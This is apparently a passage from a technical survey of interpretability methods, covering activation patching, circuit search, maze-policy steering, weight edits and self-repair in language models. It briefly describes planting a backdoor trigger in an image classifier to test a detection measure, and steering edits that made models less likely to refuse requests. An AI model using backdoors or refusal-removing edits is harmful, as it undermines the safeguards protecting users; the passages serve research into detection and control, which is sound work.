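In six of the seven networks, ablation showed that the two rules run on separate parts of the network, which that result could not establish. Removing the attention heads in three of the four layers damaged the copying but not the memorised answers. Removing the blocks of ordinary units in the same layers damaged the memorised answers instead.

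### Activation patching, step by step

A common test case for activation patching is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The researcher measures how strongly the model prefers the right name, usually by the margin, which is the score it gives to "Mary" minus the score it gives to "John". The procedure then takes three runs:

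1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt that lacks the deciding information. A third name could replace the second "John", for example.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of these prompts again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the other run. The model computes everything after that point afresh.

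Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary. For example, if the margin is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and patching in one clean activation raises the corrupted run's margin to 2, the patch has restored (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)), or three quarters, of the difference. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score whole circuits with the same kind of fraction, which they call faithfulness. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the full model's margin.

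A large effect shows that the activation differs between the two prompts in a way that can change the answer, given the state of the rest of the network. If there is no effect, the component may play no part in the decision, another component may supply the same information or compensate for the loss, or the two prompts may not differ in the information that the component carries. In the hand-built counting network, for example, swapping the error signals between "(())" and "((()" changes nothing because they are zero for both, yet the network needs them to reject "())(".

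The replacement value can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a group of twelve neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting the twelve to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions, so the group appeared to store the answers.

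But when Yavuz replaced the twelve activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly constant from one question to the next. The model relied on a steady signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. Patching from other questions revealed this, which a comparison with random neurons could not have done.

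### Causal abstraction

A stronger test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm is to check that every intervention on a step of the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. If so, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test requires an algorithm with explicit intermediate values and a mapping that specifies which activations stand for each value.

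The test uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input, replaces one intermediate value with the value it takes on the source input, and records the answer. The researcher then runs the network on the base input and replaces the activations that the mapping assigns to that value with those from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree.

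The counting network shows why this is useful. Suppose the base is "()))" and the source is "(())". Neither string distinguishes the two parenthesis rules, since the base fails both and the source passes both. The Equal-Count algorithm's only intermediate value is the final balance. Setting it to 0, its value for "(())", makes the algorithm answer True.

The network's averaged balances for "()))" are 1, 0, −1/3 and −1/2. Patching the last of these with the 0 from "(())" gives 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, the same averages that "())(" produces, so the network answers False. Equal-Count predicts True, so this result rules it out without using a separating string.

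Patching can thus put a network into a state that no familiar input produces, which is a large advantage over checking outputs on familiar data. It is also a risk, because the network might respond to an artificial state in a way it never does in ordinary use.

The strength of the test also depends on which mappings are allowed. Sun and Toneva point out that every circuit is trivially an abstraction of itself. They also cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that makes the test nearly uninformative if researchers may choose any mapping, however complicated. A match is informative only if the mapping is restricted enough that the test could have failed.

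### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Restricting the mappings still leaves more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

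The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates. A reading was consistent if translating a unit's inputs into 0s and 1s and applying the gate gave the same result as running the unit and translating its activation. The circuits averaged about 536 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543.

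They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units whose activations could stand for the intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including several for each algorithm, so the same network passed the test for both.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

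XOR is easy to criticize in this way because it has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there is little to distinguish the candidates. When the researchers trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A richer task may therefore exclude more candidates, but not necessarily enough. A larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

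### Circuits with few edges in common

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they use programs to search for them. These programs look for a small set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, that preserves the model's answers. One widely used program, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt and removing the edge if the output hardly changes.

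Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits that perform the same task. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found two circuits for indirect object identification with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model's edges. Both chose the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

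The result of a search can also depend on arbitrary choices. ACDC examines the attention heads within a layer one after another, although their order has no meaning. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the heads, the circuits ACDC found had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them and 608 appeared in at least one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task coexist in the model and are active in its normal operation. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they remove all the edges of the first circuit from the full model, nearly all of the second circuit remains, yet the model chooses the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. Either the few edges the two circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is inactive.

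There is evidence for the former. After twenty searches, only 11 edges appeared in all the circuits, but those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues narrowed them down to three edges that still gave 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that no single edge is indispensable. When they separated the prompts by the order of the names, they also found circuits without any of the three edges. For the mixed task, however, searches that excluded all three edges never found a circuit above 80%. The results fit a small shared core surrounded by interchangeable parts at least as well as they fit many separate mechanisms.

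The overlap also depends on how much researchers require a circuit to preserve, so some of the variety comes from an undemanding test. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also present a theorem on the existence of low-overlap circuits. They assume that each edge contributes separately to the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is approximately the sum of its edges' contributions. They then assume that two sets of edges, E_A and E_B, overlap little and have nearly equal total contributions, differing by at most δ in any score on any prompt.

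They also assume that the model's preferred answer outscores every other answer by at least γ, and that pruning the model to a circuit shifts no score by more than δ, where δ < γ/2. Pruning can therefore shrink the lead by at most 2δ, which is less than γ, so both circuits give the same answers as the full model.

This last step is correct, but most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. The circuits have low overlap because the theorem starts from edge sets with low overlap. Their accuracy follows solely from the assumption about pruning. As stated, that assumption covers any circuit, so it implies that one could remove every edge without changing an answer. The experiments contradict this, because removing just two or three edges ruined GPT-2's performance.

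The proof does include an argument that matching edge sets exist. Let E be the number of edges and s the number in each circuit, so that there are "E choose s" possible circuits. A circuit's total contribution is a list of D numbers, one for each score on each prompt. If B is the largest contribution that any edge makes, each of these numbers lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into steps of width δ sorts the circuits into at most

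K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits share a box and have nearly equal totals. If there are enough circuits per box, two of them must also have low overlap.

The counting condition is hard to meet. In the proof, each attention head and each block of ordinary units contributes one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. Each number needs at least two steps, so K is at least 2^D. A test set of more than 156 prompts therefore gives more boxes than circuits, even with one score per prompt. The experiments use a finer division into about 32,500 edges, but Chen and colleagues do not show that the condition holds there.

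The argument has another gap, because two circuits in the same box agree with each other but could both be far from the full model. The theorem therefore shows only that if a model contains two low-overlap edge sets with matching effects, and both stay close to the full model, then both preserve its answers. Experiments have to test whether real models contain such sets.

### Different circuits that do the same job

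Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used a copying task in which a model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and then has to produce the target. The words in each condition came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture. The researchers ran three searches per condition in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

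Most of the variation between the circuits found for rare and common words came from the search itself. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared only 37% of their combined edges, which made them seem separate, but circuits from repeated searches within the same band shared only 39%.

The researchers then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, whereas edges doing specialised work should have helped mainly on their own band. When the researchers swapped the internal state at the final position between prompts from different bands, the answer followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model.

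A method that finds no difference might be unable to detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore applied the same circuit search and transfer tests to their cue-controlled networks, where ablation had already separated the copying rule from the memorised one. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

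A circuit can also look nearly complete because researchers test it with edges that are not part of it. Many studies keep every output of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search did not select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to find one circuit and assume there is one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and searched for a single circuit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. But a circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and a circuit for the box questions alone scored only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined two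 sets of components, and one could not tell this from its high faithfulness.

The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks while keeping the relation between question and answer the same. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant's prompts about as well as the circuit found for those prompts. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did.

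Some failures were large. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. Edge overlap was a poor guide, with a median of 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways and 0.55 when they transferred only one way.

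### Testing a group of neurons subset by subset

Yavuz examined how much of a group researchers need to patch to change an answer. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their activations with values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. The models then usually preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Patching twelve random neurons never had this effect.

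Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. The last column of the table counts only questions whose answer changed when all twelve neurons were patched.

| Model | Answers changed by all twelve neurons | Smallest subset that changes the Lion King answer | Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
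| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each change the answer may belong to a single mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly added up, with each neuron pushing the answer a little further toward the intermediate step. If the model starts with only a slight preference for the right answer, several small groups can therefore each change the answer. Non-overlapping subsets indeed occurred in 13 of 15 cases where this initial margin was small, and in 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs an independent check.

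Patching these neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin in a typical case. Part of the effect was therefore general disruption, so the neurons may carry less information about Simba than the changed answers suggest.

### Measuring whether two networks share a mechanism

Units in separately trained networks do not correspond to one another, so researchers cannot simply compare the networks unit by unit. Lubana and colleagues compare which input changes leave each network's performance intact. Two measures from 2026 use the weights or the activations instead.

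*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes tensor similarity, a measure for comparing networks that only add and multiply. Every output of such a network is a polynomial in its inputs, and different weights can give the same polynomial, just as 3xy + yx and 2xy + 2yx both equal 4xy. Tensor similarity merges equivalent terms and then compares the coefficients, much as cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows. It equals 1 exactly when one network's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input.

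Because the measure uses no test data, it can detect behaviour that a test set would miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then added training images in which a small black diamond always meant "9". The network learned this trigger with 96% success and was still 81% accurate on normal test images. The researchers compared versions of the network saved before and after they added these images. They calculated how clearly each measure separated the two groups by subtracting the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within them.

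| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weights, number by number | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison works best, but only someone who already knows the trigger can make it. Tensor similarity's main limitation is that most current networks are not polynomials. It also identifies the rule a network follows rather than its mechanism. A network that sorts a list and one that searches for duplicates would score 1 if they gave the same outputs on every possible input. The score helps predict whether two networks will make the same decisions, but it doesn't show that the same internal edit would redirect both.

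Sun and Toneva try to compare mechanisms without describing them. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. No one can list all these networks, so their procedure, Congruity, creates a sample by altering components outside each network's circuit to produce variants that should still work in the same way. It then checks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can convert one into the other with little error.

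The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if this happens only half the time, because the comparison is then no better than chance at distinguishing the networks. Sun and Toneva tested this method on six hand-built algorithms for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that counted duplicates.

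Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and they could not explain why.

Congruity depends on the circuit chosen for each network, and circuits are not unique. If the search misses an important component, the variants may no longer share the original mechanism. Sun and Toneva also proved bounds that connect similar activations with equivalent algorithms, but the upper bound becomes loose when a description is so abstract that very different networks satisfy it. Networks can also have similar activations on familiar inputs but follow different rules, as Huang and Rajan found in recurrent networks.

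### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the lack of a unique explanation is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. Several explanations may do this equally well, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On a stricter view, an explanation should identify how the network actually reaches its answer, so two incompatible explanations can't both be right.

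Researchers with these views disagreed about a method that searches the activations for directions that match the steps of an algorithm. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that patching along such a direction can activate a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the network's normal computation. The patch then succeeds, but the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that the explanation can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

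Those who want a unique explanation can set stricter tests. A full causal abstraction, for example, would have to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. Stricter tests seem to narrow the range of explanations, since Chen and colleagues found circuits that were more alike when they required a match to all of the model's probabilities. But the two least similar circuits still shared only about a third of their combined edges.

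The pragmatic view also needs qualifying, because correct predictions on familiar inputs aren't enough, as the parenthesis rules show. Several explanations are harmless if they agree about the inputs and interventions that matter for the researcher's purpose. If they disagree there, the researcher has to look for an input or a patch for which they predict different results. Changing a decision with an edit doesn't settle the disagreement, because the edit can act through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

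## Can a decision be redirected by editing activations?

Editing activations can redirect a network's decision, and sometimes changing a single number is enough. In the clearest example, a network guides an agent through mazes, and editing one activation often sends the agent to a place the researchers chose. Similar edits work less reliably in language models. The effect of removing a component is harder to interpret, because the rest of the network often compensates for part of the loss.

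### A maze network with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a policy network, which chooses an agent's next action from what the agent observes. This one has 3.5 million weights. At each step, it receives a picture of a maze and moves the agent up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It received a reward when the agent reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze during training.

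Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner therefore earned almost the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the network still moves through mazes competently but toward a goal its makers did not intend. Unlike the parenthesis networks, which mostly differed from one another, this single network switched between two rules from maze to maze.

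To test whether the switching was predictable, Mini and colleagues used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They fitted a simple statistical model to three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model made a little over a third fewer errors.

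The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so it would not affect a planner that considered only path length. The agent seems to be attracted to the cheese partly because of how close it looks.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for 32,768 activations in all. Each grid roughly preserves the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with high values where the cheese was.

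They tested these channels by activation patching, replacing their values with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect decisions mainly through the cheese's location, though the 11% indicates that they also carry some other information. The 60% of cases without a change are only weak evidence against this reading, because a different cheese location can still call for the same first move, and the unedited policy sometimes ignores the cheese.

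The researchers then stopped using the second maze and instead set one activation in channel 55, one of the eleven channels, to +5.5. They ran the rest of the network as usual. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. It didn't always do so, just as it didn't always go to real cheese.

To measure this control, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. For each square they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n moves on the direct path from the start, and computed the geometric mean

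normalized path probability = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this measure averaged 0.647 when only channel 55 was edited. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695. Over ten steps, a value of 0.95 means a 60% chance of walking the path without a wrong move, while a value of 0.65 means a chance of about 1%. The averages include both easy and hard target squares. The easy ones lay near the route from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner, so the pull toward the corner still affected the edited network.

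Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Real cheese changes the picture, so it affects every circuit that responds to cheese, whereas the edits affect only the known channels at one layer. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find. Some of the gap could also arise because raising one value doesn't reproduce the pattern that real cheese produces.

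### Adding and subtracting a goal

The channel edits changed where the network's cheese-seeking mechanism sent the agent, while steering vectors changed the balance between the two goals. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. They made a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable top-right point was higher.

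Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and adding the top-right vector made it more likely to head for the corner. Applying both edits together produced both effects. Adding the cheese vector had no effect, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to head for the corner.

A steering vector does not necessarily work as well when added as when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same result as preventing the network from detecting the cheese. If the vector mainly represents the presence of cheese, adding it when the maze already contains cheese would give the network no new information.

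Editing activations can redirect a decision mechanism without weakening it. The weights never change, and the original behaviour returns as soon as the edit stops. Moving the cheese signal works because the later layers still respond to it as they did in training. The ease of these edits therefore doesn't mean that the network learned the rule only weakly.

Later work has looked for better ways to choose such edits. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) trains a policy only to reach a goal on a small grid with two routes to it, then introduces a preference for one route afterwards. It fits the edit with a gradient update, as one would otherwise update the weights. The usual way to find a steering vector would be to compare activations from runs on the two routes, but this labels every step by its run's route, including steps that have nothing to do with the choice.

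A fixed vector also cannot adapt to changing circumstances. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), the network controlling a team of robots keeps its weights fixed, while a second network chooses new edits to its activations as the robots' situation changes. The second network has to learn by reinforcement because nobody can tell which edit is right until the robots have acted on it. Much of the control then lies in the second network rather than in a simple edit.

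### How reliable is steering in language models?

Researchers usually steer a language model while it runs, though some also steer it during training. A common way to find a steering vector is to collect activations on examples with and without a behaviour and subtract one average from the other.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what they intended. Steering worked better when the differences between examples with and without the behaviour pointed in similar directions. If these differences point in different directions, their average may not represent the behaviour well for any particular input.

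In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared steering a model with asking it to follow an instruction. They chose five requirements that a program can check: writing in lowercase, using one sentence, avoiding commas, ending with a question, and ending with "Hope this helps!" They derived steering vectors from questions with and without the instruction, then applied them to new questions that didn't contain it. A separate test required models to use software tools over several conversation turns. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best steering method for each model and test.

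| Model | Instructions: no help | Instructions: steering | Instructions: prompt | Tools: no help | Tools: steering | Tools: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 39.3 | 95.6 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.5 | 28.0 | 90.9 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.5 | 34.0 | 89.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Steering clearly changed the models' behaviour, but it was far less dependable than a written instruction. It was more effective for lowercase, but it never produced the fixed ending. That failure is perhaps unsurprising, since a fixed vector would have to specify an exact sequence of words and when to begin it. On the multi-turn tool task, steering did slightly better than prompting, but all success rates were low.

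Steering can also damage the skill it is supposed to adjust. One vector shortened Llama's mathematical reasoning by 23% but lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. Asking the model for shorter reasoning cut the length by 30%, with accuracy at 47.2%. Gains didn't always carry over to other problem sets. In Qwen, all five steering methods improved results on new problems from the collection used to derive the vectors, but none improved them on a second set from a mathematics competition. On a third set, three of the methods raised accuracy from 10% to between 23% and 27%.

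The maze network may have been an unusually favourable case because it had a map-like signal with an obvious meaning, which later layers already used to choose a direction. Many language model behaviours may have no comparable signal.

### Turning an activation edit into a weight edit

Steering has to be repeated every time the network runs. A weight edit is permanent, and whether it can reproduce an activation edit depends on the edit's form. Let h be the list of activations and d a direction of length one. The number dᵀh, which comes from multiplying matching entries and adding the products, is the amount of h that lies along d. Three common edits are:

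- removal: h − d(dᵀh)
- amplification: h + a·d(dᵀh), with a positive number a
- offset: h + b·d, with a fixed number b

The table shows how they change the amount along d when a = 0.5 and b = 2.

| Before | Removal | Amplification | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Amplification strengthens only what is already there, while an offset can introduce a feature that was absent.

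Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain why removal can become a weight edit. Suppose a component receives z and writes Wz to the residual stream, where W is a table of weights. Removing d from its output gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z,

so replacing W with W − ddᵀW has the same effect at no extra cost. Amplification works in the same way with a plus sign. Glass and colleagues add that weights cannot absorb an offset, because it doesn't depend on the activations. That is true of W, but a bias could absorb one. Mini and colleagues in fact describe adding their cheese vector as a custom bias. A model without biases at the right place would need an extra one.

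Some edits that vary with the input can also be made permanent. *WAQS* (2026) constructs a steering edit that multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant, and shows that this edit can be built into the model's weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) presents a theory that expresses a prompt's effect on each token as a small update, then combines these updates into one that no longer depends on the token.

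The effect of editing a model's weights can survive further training, though it may not always. Glass and colleagues amplified a direction for brief answers in the weights of five language models, which shortened the average answer to a request for brevity from 108 tokens to 61. After further training with reinforcement learning based on human preferences, the average was 59 tokens, compared with 96 for models that had received the same training without the edit.

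Fine-tuning on example answers gave less consistent results. The three Llama models stayed at least as brief as before, but Qwen3-14B lost most of the effect and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it, going from 72 tokens back to 128. Yet further training never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit's change to the weights in any of the experiments. Some experiments used edits that made models less likely to refuse requests, and these edits lost most of their effect under the same fine-tuning, whose data contained a few refusals. Glass and colleagues infer that the models develop other ways to produce the old behaviour, but they didn't trace these. A researcher who checked only the weights could therefore wrongly conclude that an edit still worked.

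### Editing only some components

Steering usually shifts a whole layer's output. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector v to decide which attention heads and neurons to change, and by how much. Each component with weights W receives the edit

ΔW = λ · v̂ · k̂ᵀ.

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, so the edit changes the output only along the steering direction. The list k̂ is Wᵀv, also scaled to length one. It makes the edit strongest on inputs that already lead the component to write along v. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

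λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

The settings ρ and α control the total amount of editing and how many components stay unedited. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, for example, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.15 gets 0.

At equal performance on other tasks, this method improved truthfulness by 9.8% and shortened reasoning by 12.2% compared with the best steering method. The edits for truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over neurons in many layers. That would explain why steering at a single layer barely shortened the reasoning. Sun and colleagues take the two patterns as confirmation that different kinds of component govern the two behaviours. However, the strength of each edit is based on how well the component's output lines up with v, and this correlation doesn't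 show that the component governs the behaviour. The tests show that the edits work as a group, but they don't establish that every edited component matters.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) edited image classifiers using features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. One test picture contained both a church and a golf ball, and the classifier labelled it "church". Editing the final layer's weights to either weaken the church feature or strengthen the golf-ball feature changed the label to "golf ball". Weakening the church feature also reduced accuracy on church pictures to near zero, with little effect on other classes. Steering the activations along the same features produced similar suppression.

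Flovik also measured how much weakening a decision could withstand. The edit multiplies each weight wⱼ by max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|), where cⱼ describes how strongly the chosen feature is tied to activation xⱼ, and α is the strength of the edit. If the class's score without its bias is z = Σ wⱼxⱼ, a weak edit lowers it to about z − αR, with R = Σ |cⱼ|wⱼxⱼ. The score therefore reaches zero at roughly

α_crit ≈ z/R.

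This formula can underestimate the robustness of a class that draws on several features. Suppose two activations contribute 6 and 2 to the score, with |c| equal to 0.5 and 0.1. The formula gives 8/3.2 = 2.5. But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 2 and cannot fall further, while the second lasts until α = 10. Flovik saw a similar difference between classes when weakening a "tower" feature. The classifier became worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which look like towers, but hardly worse at recognising churches, which it could also identify by stained glass or steeples.

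### Self-repair

The church class in Flovik's classifier had several sources of support from the start. But in language models, some components seem to change what they contribute after a researcher ablates another one, which is called self-repair.

Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's own output adds to the answer's final score. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the component and let all later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have restored the other 0.3.

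Kevin Wang and colleagues first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "John gave an apple to" with "Mary". After they ablated the main heads, backup heads supported the right name more strongly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then looked for self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers by replacing their activations with activations from other prompts.

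In examples where researchers ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 raised the answer's score more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late blocks of ordinary units that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that such backups came from dropout, which switches off units at random during training and so rewards spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model had been trained without dropout. They conjectured that gradient descent itself may occasionally break a component, making backups useful during training even though nothing breaks afterwards.

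They also described a toy model that shows the main difficulty in interpreting self-repair. A component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f. In one version, f always cancels x, so the output is always 0. In the other, f is 0 while x works and equals u when x is ablated, so the output is always u. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both versions, even though only the second has a backup copy of x.

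Rushing and Nanda extended the evidence to single attention heads, ordinary text and several model families. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token, sometimes restoring more than the head had contributed. They found two causes that don't require a spare copy.

Normalization is one mechanism that partly compensates for ablating an attention head. Before producing its final scores, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have more influence on those scores. Across many layers, this made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though the researchers consider the figure only a rough guide.

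The other is the loss of opposition. Suppose one component adds 1 to an answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first may also stop the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Researchers who expected a fall of 1 would count the other 0.7 as repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In one model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important neuron restored at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, but different prompts involved different neurons.

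Rushing and Nanda doubted that one mechanism could explain all self-repair, but they suggested a broader reason to expect it, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer acts to reduce the errors in the draft answer it receives. If an early head fails to do a job, a later head with the same ability would do it instead. This would be real redundancy, but it would come from shared abilities rather than from parts that exist only as spares. The backup heads in GPT-2 fit this idea, since they also move names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. Other common heads, including induction heads, did not seem to be repaired in this way.

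### Spare parts or counterweights?

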